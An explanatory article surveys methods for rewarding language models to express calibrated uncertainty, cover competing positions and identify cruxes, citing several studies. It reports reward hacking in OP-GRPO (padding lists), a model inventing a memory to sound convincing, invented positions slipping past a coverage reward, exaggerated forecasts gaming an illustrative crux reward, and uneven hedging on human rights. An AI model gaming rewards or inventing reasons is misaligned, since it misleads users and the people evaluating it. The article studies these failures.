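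The logarithmic score is proper, so the model does best when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities. The reward depends on the probability the reader gives to the right answer, so the model gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence and can't avoid a penalty by leaving out a doubtful answer. For the same reason, naming a plausible alternative raises the expected reward whenever the model's preferred answer might be wrong.

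Training has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The original model, Llama 2 7B, writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 merges each set of eight into one, adding confidence statements that reflect how many of the eight made each claim. The researchers then fine-tune Llama on the merged paragraphs. This gives the model a habit of hedging, based at first on its consistency.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO trains the fine-tuned model on 40,000 further requests, using the reader's forecast as the reward. Calling Claude for every forecast would be too expensive, so two smaller models learn to imitate Claude as a reader. One lists the answers that the paragraph offers, and the other gives each a probability.

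The substitute reader assigns a probability to each answer separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. A paragraph that made five rival answers all look certain would then get a perfect score. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract five times the gap between the total and 100%, which lowers that paragraph's score by 20 points. They prove that the reward is still proper with this penalty.

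The table compares the method with training the same kind of model to write correct paragraphs, with no reward for hedging. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE, calculated from the reader's forecasts or, for biographies, from the individual claims.

| Test | Correctness reward | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
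| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The correctness-trained model rarely hedged, so the simulated evaluation treated its confidence as 100% and its ECE equals its error rate. Imitation produced most of the improvement over that model. Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE further on every test and, on trivia, recovered the accuracy lost during imitation. As with RLCR, calibration was much worse on unfamiliar material. The higher accuracy on biographies is partly due to vagueness, since Band and colleagues found that the hedging models made more claims that were correct but imprecise.

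A hedge can also express uncertainty between options that are all wrong. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer, the model hedged on "whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland".

For the human check, crowdworkers read paragraphs from all three models for 1,008 trivia questions and gave a probability for the answer that each paragraph favoured. The ECE was close to the simulated figure, which is good evidence that training against a simulated reader can help real ones. However, the check was narrow. Only 15 of 117 candidates passed the qualifying tests, and the researchers later dropped five whose answers no longer agreed with Claude's. The remaining ten were told to read literally and ignore what they already knew.

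Band and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. The results are much weaker evidence about words like "probably" or "possibly". For the phrases in the biographies, Claude used a short list that put "possible" at 30%, while the average in the health studies was 43%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead chooses hedges from a table based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions. Like RLMF's rewriting stage, this separates choosing a phrase from estimating confidence, but a table of averages can't match every reader's interpretation.

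### Scoring each sentence against a fact-checker

Band and colleagues reward a paragraph for how well it answers one hidden question, so a misplaced hedge elsewhere in it may have no effect on the reward. Later methods check the whole answer. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, the model ends every sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with Wikipedia pages or search results and rates how far they support it. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for a sentence with confidence *q* and factual support *f* is

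1 + [*f* ln *q* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *q*)] ÷ *R*

where *R* is a constant that sets the scale. This is the logarithmic score again, extended to sentences that are partly right, and it is highest when *q* equals *f*. The scorer averages it over the sentences and adds smaller rewards for informativeness and format. A false sentence isn't penalized as such, provided the model marks it as doubtful.

Zhang and colleagues trained one version with GRPO, using a copy of the model as the fact-checker. They trained another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. Both answers in a pair contained the same sentences, but the better one gave GPT-4o's fact-checking ratings as its confidences, and the worse one gave random wrong confidences.

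The tests measured a version of ECE for partly correct sentences. They also measured the rank correlation between confidence and factual support, which shows whether better-supported sentences get higher confidence. These are the results for Llama 3 8B writing its own answers, after training on topics people had asked chatbots about. LUQ is an earlier method that samples several answers and checks how well they agree.

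| Method | ECE, chatbot topics | Correlation, chatbot topics | ECE, biographies | Correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

On chatbot topics, the original model had a lower ECE than the GRPO version, but its confidence was almost no help in identifying which sentences to distrust. Both trained versions did well on both measures, kept their answers about as long and as accurate as before, and ran about 20 times faster than LUQ because they needed to generate only one answer. Training the DPO version on the model's own fact-checking instead of GPT-4o's made it slightly worse, but it still did better than LUQ.

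These gains come from using numerical scores instead of hedges in ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues argue that hedges written into the text are hard for software to extract and compare, so they left linguistic calibration out of their tests, and it is unknown which method works better. A score for a whole sentence can also hide which part is unreliable. A confidence of 5 is ideal for a sentence that is certainly half right, but a reader might think that the whole sentence has an even chance of being true. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to split its answer into single claims and give a confidence for each. The model can then leave out the claims with the lowest confidence, which helps with factual accuracy but removes guesses that a hedge would have kept and labelled.

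Both methods need evidence that settles whether a claim is true. Zhang and colleagues limited their method to factual content because it can be checked fairly objectively. This limit excludes contested claims, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

### Training with a listener who accepts or rejects answers

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, kept the idea of a reader but simplified the reader's task to believing an answer or not. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy played a listener and gave the probability that it would accept each response. Because the listener found it hard to ignore its own knowledge, the researchers blanked out the answer itself, leaving only the tone, the details and any hedges to judge. They ranked the outcomes as follows:

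right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right but rejected > wrong but accepted

DPO then trained models on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Unlike the raters and reward models that penalise doubt wherever it appears, this ranking favours doubt in wrong answers. It also encourages caution. For example, if the two best outcomes are worth 1, a rejected right answer 0.5 and an accepted wrong answer 0, the model should sound convincing only when it is more than two thirds likely to be right. These values are illustrative, as the method uses only the order of the outcomes. Because the listener's final verdict is yes or no, the ranking does not reward making an answer sound 95% likely rather than 75% if the listener accepts it either way.

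Training the Mistral model this way raised the AUROC of the listener's probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 and lowered the ECE from 0.15 to 0.12. Training on correctness alone gave an AUROC of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.16. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters improved more, from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.80. The share of questions on which the Mistral model answered that it didn't know also rose from 1% to 25%, although no training example contained such an answer.

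Five people then judged answers from the original and trained Mistral models as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the judge already knew.

| Outcome | Original model (79 answers) | Trained model (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right but rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong but accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong and rejected | 10 | 24 |

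People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The transfer is notable because the listener was so weak. A Mistral model of the same size did no better than chance in the round trips of Petridis and colleagues. Still, hedging may not explain most of the gain. If the trained model declined a quarter of these questions too, about 20 of its 78 responses contained no answer to accept.

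The training also rewards persuasion, and the model learned to support its right answers with more details and a more authoritative tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the right month with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find such a model annoying to work with.

### Reasons and decisions

A specific hedge says why a claim is uncertain, but none of these rewards checks whether the reason is real. The Canberra paragraph could say "possibly 137 entries, because the organizers disqualified some" or "because the records are incomplete". If both versions leave the reader at 40%, they earn the same reward under linguistic calibration, even if the model invented both reasons. LoVeC scores a number and ignores any explanation. LACIE's listener responds to explanations, but only to how convincing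 they sound. The original Mistral model supported its Pearl Harbor answer with the claim that it remembered reading about the attack in school. A false reason like this would help earn a reward whenever it persuaded the listener to accept a correct answer.

The case that calibrated hedging improves decisions is mostly theoretical. Band and colleagues show that a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from each way of choosing, and so pick the best one. But their experiment measured forecasts rather than choices, and they told participants to set aside their own knowledge, which a doctor or an investor would not do. LACIE's trivia game is closer to a direct test because players decided whether to accept each answer, but five people playing with nothing at stake can't show how hedges affect choices when some mistakes are worse than others. A direct test would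 give people the same decisions with hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, and compare the outcomes of their choices.

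## Rewarding an answer for covering competing positions

RLCR and similar methods score one answer at a time, so a model that is 60% sure of a diagnosis doesn't list the other diagnoses that make up the remaining 40%. A doctor would list them. For example, a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen may have appendicitis or a kidney stone, and the answer should include both until tests distinguish them. A scorer can still grade the probabilities of several answers if it has a reference list of acceptable ones. Questions of value and policy have no such list, so a developer has to write one or let a model judge which positions an answer should cover.

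### Several answers, each with a probability

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to sets of answers. The model reasons once and then writes a fixed number of different answers, each with its own confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for an answer on the reference list and 0 for any other,

reward = number of right answers − average of (*q* − *c*)² over the set

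For a set of one, this is the RLCR reward. A set that contains duplicates earns nothing.

In one of the paper's medical examples, a 61-year-old man has chest pain, a fever and a cough that brings up blood. The trained model gave pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The reference list has nine plausible diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the score is 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²) ÷ 3 = 1.58. The model lost little by ranking the wrong diagnosis first, because each right answer adds a full point and the total penalty for the confidences can't exceed one point.

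The model still maximizes its expected reward by stating honest probabilities. In a set of three, an answer with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/3 to the reward on average if the model states *q* = *p*, and less if it states anything else. That amount rises with *p*, so the model does best to list the three most likely answers with their true probabilities.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and on short programming tasks. The table compares sets of three answers with three separate samples from an RLCR model. Coverage measures how many correct answers a set contains.

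| Task and reward | Coverage | First answer right | ECE of first answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, RLCR | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis, RLCR for sets | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR for sets | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Programming, RLCR | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Programming, RLCR for sets | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

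Coverage rose on every task, and the model used fewer than half as many tokens. The training was necessary, because asking the RLCR diagnosis model for three answers gave a coverage of only 0.49. But the trained model's first diagnosis was right 12 percentage points less often, which matters to a reader who will act on only one.

Calibration got worse on HotpotQA because the model tended to divide 100% among its three answers. The right answer was among them for fewer than 30% of the questions, so a calibrated total would usually have been far below 100%. Puri and colleagues note that a model could in principle learn to stop doing this by trying other totals during training, but it didn't. Doing the same on a disputed question would mislead readers, since probabilities that add up to 100% imply that no position outside the list could be right.

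### Overton pluralism and OP-GRPO

Nobody can mark "the state should raise the minimum wage" as right or wrong in this way. One alternative is to reward an answer for the positions it includes. The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting the range of reasonable positions on a question in a single answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models towards this aim with a method called OP-GRPO, described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*.

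Fu and colleagues took their reference positions from ValuePrism, a collection of situations such as playing video games when there is no work to do. An OpenAI model wrote down the values, rights and duties at stake in each situation, and people from varied backgrounds checked them. About half of the 31,028 situations had positions that repeated one another. Fu and colleagues deleted the repeats, using three votes from Qwen3-14B on each suspect pair. Where only three or four positions remained, the same model wrote more, which people then reviewed and edited. The final set has 30,781 situations with at least five positions each. Fu and colleagues call these "human reference perspectives", although language models wrote them. They warn that the positions may lean towards the values of majority groups.

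The trained model writes a list of positions, one sentence each, and a summary in ordinary prose. The program that calculates the reward takes the positions from the list, and the summary is for the user.

To compare the list with the reference positions, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a small sentence-similarity model on 15,328 triples, each made up of a position, a rewording of it and a different position. The model turns sentences into vectors and scores each pair by how closely the vectors point in the same direction. A score of at least 0.70 counts as a match. In a test with hand-paraphrased positions, this method found every correct pair in 94% of cases, compared with 82% for the best of four language models, and was more than ten times as fast. The test doesn't show how the method handles a caricature of a position.

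Sentences about one situation share many words, so several of them can resemble the same reference position. The program therefore masks words that come from the question and accepts a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match. It then removes both from further matching, so no reference position counts twice. When the researchers trained a model without this step, the coverage score on questions with five reference positions was 39.4 instead of 54.6.

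The reward has three parts, with a maximum total of 2.0.

- **Coverage, up to 1.5.** Any match at all earns 0.3, and the answer earns another 0.3 on reaching each of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the reference positions.
- **Uniqueness, up to 0.3.** The answer earns 0.3 if all its positions are distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, and 0.1 if more than 60% are.
- **Format, up to 0.2.** The answer earns this for correct tags, for sentences that follow the template, and for using the names of the positions again in the summary. Near-duplicate lines cost 0.2, but the format reward never falls below zero.

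Before reinforcement learning, the models learned the format from 16,000 example answers by Qwen3-14B. GRPO then used 12,000 situations.

The uniqueness reward has a small weight, but without it, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. Fu and colleagues call this reward hacking, since a longer list has more chances to match something. Answer length stabilized when the uniqueness reward was included, but giving it the same weight as coverage cut the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7.

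### What the coverage scores measure

To test the models, the researchers used a separate language model to estimate the probability that an answer implies each reference position. The score is the average of these probabilities, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked for several views | After OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
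| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 39.2 | not trained |

The prompt for the trained models asked for a structured, comprehensive analysis and the model's opinions, but did not mention multiple perspectives. All three models scored higher than the much larger GPT-5.4, and their summaries were fairly short, at about 330 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B.

Some of this lead probably comes from learning how ValuePrism divides a question. The test situations come from the same collection as the training situations, so their reference positions are again values, rights and duties. The untrained models were instead prompted for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints. An answer could cover the economics of a policy well and still miss a reference position about the "right to leisure".

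Results on a second test, OP-Bench, support this reading. It has 60 questions on social and political matters, each with opinions that people wrote in their own words, sorted into groups of similar views. An answer's score is the share of these groups that it represents well, as judged by a model. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.326 when asked for several views and only 0.359 after OP-GRPO training, a gain of 10%, compared with 72% on the ValuePrism test. Qwen3-8B improved more, from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441.

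Fu and colleagues also changed the benchmark's grading instructions. The original grader judges whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which tends to favour answers that take that person's side. The altered grader checks whether the answer contains at least one clear position that matches the person's view. This suits the aim of Overton pluralism better, but a person whose view appears only in the eighth sentence of a long list may still not feel represented.

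### Invented positions and missing weights

Suppose the question is whether to raise the minimum wage, and the reference list has five positions: a living wage, employers' freedom to set pay, jobs for young workers, lower spending on benefits, and the survival of small firms. An answer that presents the first three without repetition, in the right format, earns 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7.

Now the model adds a fourth position, that national pride requires a higher wage floor than the neighbouring countries have. It matches nothing on the list. The matching program ignores unmatched sentences and the new position is distinct from the others, so the reward is still 1.7. An invented position can even raise the reward. If an answer lists five positions and two of them repeat each other, 80% are distinct, which earns 0.1 for uniqueness. Adding an invented sixth position raises the distinct share to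 83% and the uniqueness reward to 0.2.

A model can also leave out a real position without losing any reward, because matching any four of the five positions earns the full 1.5 for coverage.

Subtracting points for unmatched positions would discourage the model from inventing them, but would also penalise any genuine position missing from the list. For example, regional differences in living costs are a serious consideration in setting a minimum wage, but they are not among the five on the list. The penalty would therefore push the model to repeat the list, although without it the reward gives the model no incentive to be selective.

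The reward does not depend on how many people hold a position or how good the evidence for it is. Under the definition of Overton pluralism that Fu and colleagues use, an answer should also indicate trade-offs, uncertainties, and where each position applies. Their reward leaves these out, and the effect is visible in a sample answer about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. The trained model listed 13 positions, counting the right to property separately from the duty not to steal, and the rule of law separately from the duty to uphold the law. It gave the privacy of public officials as much space as justice for the victims. The answer doesn't show which arguments matter most or how they affect one another.

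The reward for sets of answers is better designed in this respect. A model can also pad the last place in its list with a wrong diagnosis without losing reward, but only if it assigns that diagnosis a probability of 0%, which the reader can see.

### Rewarding closeness to written traits

In character training, Anthropic writes traits that describe how its model Claude should behave, and rewards answers that fit them better, rather than counting positions against a list. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), Claude first writes messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. It then reads the traits, writes several answers to each message, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic trains a preference model on these rankings, and people check how each trait changes Claude's behaviour.

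Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) confirms that this training is reinforcement learning and lists seven of the traits that concern politics. Under one, Claude should avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". Under another, it should discuss different perspectives without taking sides on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Anthropic also wants Claude to present several perspectives wherever there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". By contrast, an earlier trait encourages Claude to disagree with views it considers unethical, extreme or factually mistaken.

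Unlike OP-GRPO, a grader that judges the whole answer can in principle mark down an invented position, or one that gets more space than it deserves. It is unknown whether Claude's rankings do this. Anthropic does not give the full list of traits, the instructions for ranking, the amount of training data, or the weight of this reward relative to others, such as the reward for helpfulness. It also reports no experiment comparing models with and without the political traits. Its tests of political even-handedness use pairs of opposed prompts, but they also include a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) asking for the same behaviour, so they cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

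*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, a post by outside researchers about Claude 3 Opus, acknowledges that the details of Anthropic's pipeline are unknown and uses an open method instead. The newsletter Interconnects describes one such method, in which a larger model reads the traits and writes the preferred answers, while the untrained model writes the rejected ones without seeing the traits. Results from this method show what trait-based training can do, but they may not apply to Anthropic's version.

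Anthropic's more recent rules, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), make balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default that a business building on Claude can turn off, for instance to write one-sided material for debate practice. Azar (2026) reports in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses this document directly in training, including to rank responses. A ranking model therefore has to judge both whether a topic is controversial and whether the user wants balance.

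### Deciding which questions are contested

False balance means presenting a well-established finding and a fringe view that rejects it as about equally credible. Science communication researchers have long warned that it weakens the public's sense that experts agree. Rewarding coverage could encourage false balance. If the reference list for "Are vaccines safe?" includes the claim that vaccines cause autism, an answer gets as much reward for including that claim as for including the evidence against it.

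Models do not necessarily drift into false balance by themselves. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models drifted into false balance. On climate change, one Llama model used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. This firmness did not extend to vaccines, where the same model rebutted myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing pressure on climate change, its statements of fact became weaker while its corrections of myths became stronger.

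Models also treat some subjects as contested even when told to take a side. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), researchers told models to answer yes or no, and the models nearly always did so on most topics. On abortion and LGBT rights, however, they tended to give a balanced answer instead of a direct one. This difference probably comes from choices people made in training, whether or not they intended it.

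In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) studied answers about human rights, a subject on which they think balance is wrong. They wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a group should have the right to a fair hearing. They asked seven models these questions about 205 national and stateless groups and collected more than 4,700 answers from each model. An answer counted as hedging if it mentioned or implied an opposing view, however briefly. It did not count if it raised the opposing view only to refute it firmly, or if it described how well a country protects the right in practice. Two model graders had to agree before an answer counted.

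| Model | Groups for which it hedged at least once |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% |

The table shows the share of groups for which a model hedged on at least one of 23 questions, so hedging was rarer than the table may suggest. For the worst-affected groups, some models hedged on up to 6 of the 23 questions. No model hedged on slavery or torture, and models hedged most on the right to take part in elections. Adding "given their history" to the questions increased hedging in every model.

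Hedging differed between groups by a statistically significant amount in four of the seven models, though the test is only approximate because most groups had no hedged answers. For example, when asked whether members of one group should have the right to return to their country, a model said yes and cited the Declaration, but when asked about another group, it gave arguments against, including national security and illegal immigration.

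Javed and colleagues argue that the Declaration expresses a broad consensus, so the right number of hedges is zero. They acknowledge that critics of human rights law point to its colonial legacy, but reply that anticolonial movements have used the same law against foreign intervention. A harder objection is that people can accept a right and still dispute how it applies. Whether someone has a right to return to "their" country may depend on which country that is, and for stateless peoples the question can touch on separatism. This could justify some of the hedges, but not hedging for only one of two groups whose claims are equally disputed. The study did not measure how disputed each claim was.

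The study did not trace the cause. Javed and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward answers that many different raters consider harmless, which would make mentioning the other side a safe choice. If so, developers could produce this kind of hedging without deciding to reward balance.

### Listing positions and stating conclusions

One reason to present many positions is that a model that gives everyone the same answer can shift opinion on a large scale. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated models changed users' views. They argue that training towards one consensus answer also pushes minority views aside, whereas an answer that gives the reasons for each position lets people choose by their own values. Anthropic similarly says that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to help users form their own judgment.

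In 2024, Anthropic rejected two possible solutions to this problem, training a model to hold moderate opinions and training it to have none. Moderate opinions are still a single political outlook, and a model trained to say it has no opinions would appear more objective than it is. The same criticism applies to a list of positions, since whoever compiles it decides what counts as reasonable, and readers may mistake it for a neutral survey.

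The argument for stating a conclusion is that listing competing positions can mislead readers. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs to know that they don't, and an answer that lists both views without saying so misrepresents the evidence, even if it reports accurately what people say. On moral questions, such as a group's right to a fair hearing, listing objections can suggest that the group's rights are open to debate when another group's are not.

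Defenders of Overton pluralism can reply that the aim covers only reasonable positions, which excludes the claim about autism. But the result then depends on who decides what is reasonable, and the Overton window is a poor guide because it tracks what is acceptable at the time. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a model trained to cover the positions they accepted would have presented support for slavery as one defensible position among several. Whether a claim is widely accepted also doesn't settle whether it is true.

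Supporters of stating conclusions face a similar difficulty, because a consensus can be wrong and a model trained to repeat it would be slow to correct the error. The best solution is a calibrated answer, in which the model states the conclusion the evidence favours, gives its confidence in that conclusion, and mentions serious dissent along with the support for it. The dissent does not need equal space.

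Many disputes also involve both facts and values. Whether a 10% rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment is a question of fact, so a model should say what the research suggests and how far the estimates differ. Whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others is a question of value, so the model should present several positions fairly. A single coverage reward for the whole answer treats "no jobs would be lost" and "a living wage matters more than a few lost jobs" as two positions of the same kind. A developer could apply the coverage reward only to the value question and reward calibration on the factual claims that evidence can settle, but someone would first have to separate the two, and economists who disagree about the job losses would not all separate them in the same way.

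## Rewarding an answer for saying what a disagreement turns on

Suppose two answers address whether a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment. The first reports that some economists find clear job losses and others find almost none. The second adds that the economists disagree about whether a neighbouring state shows what would have happened without the rise, so a reader can check how similar the neighbouring states are. A coverage reward scores the two answers equally, because the explanation adds no new position.

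Rewarding a model for explaining a disagreement requires a way to check whether the explanation is right. Later events or studies may provide that check if the dispute is about evidence, but they may never do so if it is about values. The design of the reward therefore depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Kinds of disagreement

People can disagree about the minimum wage in several ways, and different things would help in each case.

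| Kind | Example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many teenagers earn the minimum wage now | Better data |
| Forecasts | Whether shops will replace cashiers with machines within five years | Waiting for evidence |
| Causes | Whether employers have the power to hold wages down | Research |
| Definitions | Whether a cut in working hours counts as a lost job | Agreeing on terms |
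| Values | Whether the state may interfere in a private contract | Negotiation |
| Priorities | Whether higher pay matters more than more jobs, when both sides want both | Negotiation |

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for conflicts of values, gaps in assumptions, and differences in definitions and priorities. A user enters an argument and picks up to three of six worldviews, such as libertarian or ecological social-democratic. A language model then receives a written profile of each one and explains how someone who holds it would judge the argument. For a universal basic income, the social-democratic view is to support the policy as a form of collective welfare, while the libertarian objection is that redistribution violates property rights. The social-democratic profile also defines "freedom" as the capability to flourish, whereas the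 libertarian one defines it as the absence of coercion.

The program assumes that everyone accepts the argument's premises, so it is better suited to finding differences in values and assumptions than disputes about the evidence. In a test with 52 people, users rated the clarity of its analysis of disagreements at 4.07 out of 5, but Stieger and colleagues left the correctness of its explanations to future work. Even describing the worldviews was hard, as three philosophy students who rated how much each of 16 dimensions mattered to each worldview differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases.

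Real disputes may involve values less often than this design assumes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, and a third merged the results. The models also supplied unstated premises in the arguments for 76% of the conclusions.

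The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different guests, and had the models find claims that contradicted each other. For each contradiction, the models judged whether resolving another would make it disappear. Those that would remain are the root disagreements, which make good candidates for cruxes. The table shows the share of root disagreements of each kind, with that kind's share of all premises in brackets.

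| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) |
| Jobs | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) |
| Human relationships | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) |

The guests cited many facts but seldom disputed each other's. Values accounted for only 11% of the root disagreements about survival and 7% of those about jobs. They accounted for a third of those about relationships, but that debate was small, and the difference between this share and values' share of the premises was not statistically significant.

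Two guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. More data could bring them closer together, but would do little to resolve the disagreement between two other guests, Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman. Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, argues that such companions reduce loneliness. Huberman, a neuroscientist, does not dispute her measurements, but doubts that a bond with a machine is the good they are meant to measure.

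Speakers often leave their values unstated, so this method could miss some conflicts. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises by assuming that each guest was arguing coherently. Human reviewers found no problems in 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the sorting of disagreements into kinds. Koçak and colleagues point out that a project in which opposed experts debated AI risk for weeks also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causes rather than moral conflict.

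### An illustrative reward for cruxes

Learning the answer to a crux should change a forecast, so a scorer can measure how much it changes. The following reward is an illustration and does not come from a study.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that fewer teenagers in a certain state will have jobs a year after a 10% rise in its minimum wage. A model generates the sub-question "Will the state's restaurants cut staff in the first six months?" "Yes" and "no" are equally likely, and "yes" would move the forecast to 80% and "no" to 20%. An honest forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 before the answer is known and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 afterwards. The reward for the sub-question is the reduction in expected score, 0.09.

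A vaguer sub-question, such as whether the economy will show signs of weakness, might move the forecast only to 52% or 48%. The expected Brier score would then fall from 0.25 to 0.2496, a gain of 0.0004. In general, if "yes" has probability *r* and the two answers move the forecast to *p*₁ and *p*₀,

gain = *r*(*p*₁ − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)(*p*₀ − *p*)²

This gain is the resolution term of the Brier score, with cases grouped by the answer to the sub-question instead of by confidence level. A dramatic event adds little to the gain if it is very unlikely.

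If the model supplied these forecasts, it could raise its reward by claiming that every answer would move its forecast to 0% or 100%. To prevent this, the scorer can wait until both outcomes are known and reward the actual improvement in the Brier score. In the example, honestly reporting a move to 80% or 20% still gives an average reward of 0.09, while exaggerating it to 100% or 0% gives only 0.05. The starting forecast must still come from someone else, because the model could raise its average reward to 0.25 by falsely reporting that it started at 10%.

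Even with honest forecasts, the reward can favour useless sub-questions. "Will official statistics show fewer teenagers in work a year after the rise?" nearly restates the original question. Its answer would settle the forecast completely, so it earns the maximum reward of 0.25 without explaining anything. Requiring sub-questions that can be answered earlier helps only a little, because the model can ask about the figures for the eleventh month.

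A sub-question can also be informative without being a crux. A recession would probably reduce teenage employment, so asking whether one is coming could earn a high reward. But economists on both sides accept that recessions reduce employment, and they could not use the answer to work out which side is right about the minimum wage. To detect that a sub-question is informative but not a crux, the scorer needs forecasts from both sides.

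Disputes about values are even harder to score, because there is no outcome to check an answer against. A model trained on this reward would still have an incentive to claim that they depend on a factual question. Someone who opposes minimum wages on principle might then read that the dispute depends on restaurant staffing.

### Questions that divide human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured cruxes using forecasts from both sides of a dispute. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

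One of the researchers' two measures, the value of information, is the average change in one person's beliefs when they learn the answer to a question, as in the illustration above. The researchers calculated it with a logarithmic score, partly because the sceptics' forecasts were so low. Moving a forecast from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the estimated risk but barely changes a Brier score.

A question's value of discrimination is how much closer two people's beliefs would be, on average, once both knew the answer. It is negative if the answer would drive them further apart. In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree because Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely, so learning whether it happens would remove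 nearly all of their disagreement. The recession question would have a high value of information for the two groups of economists but a value of discrimination near zero.

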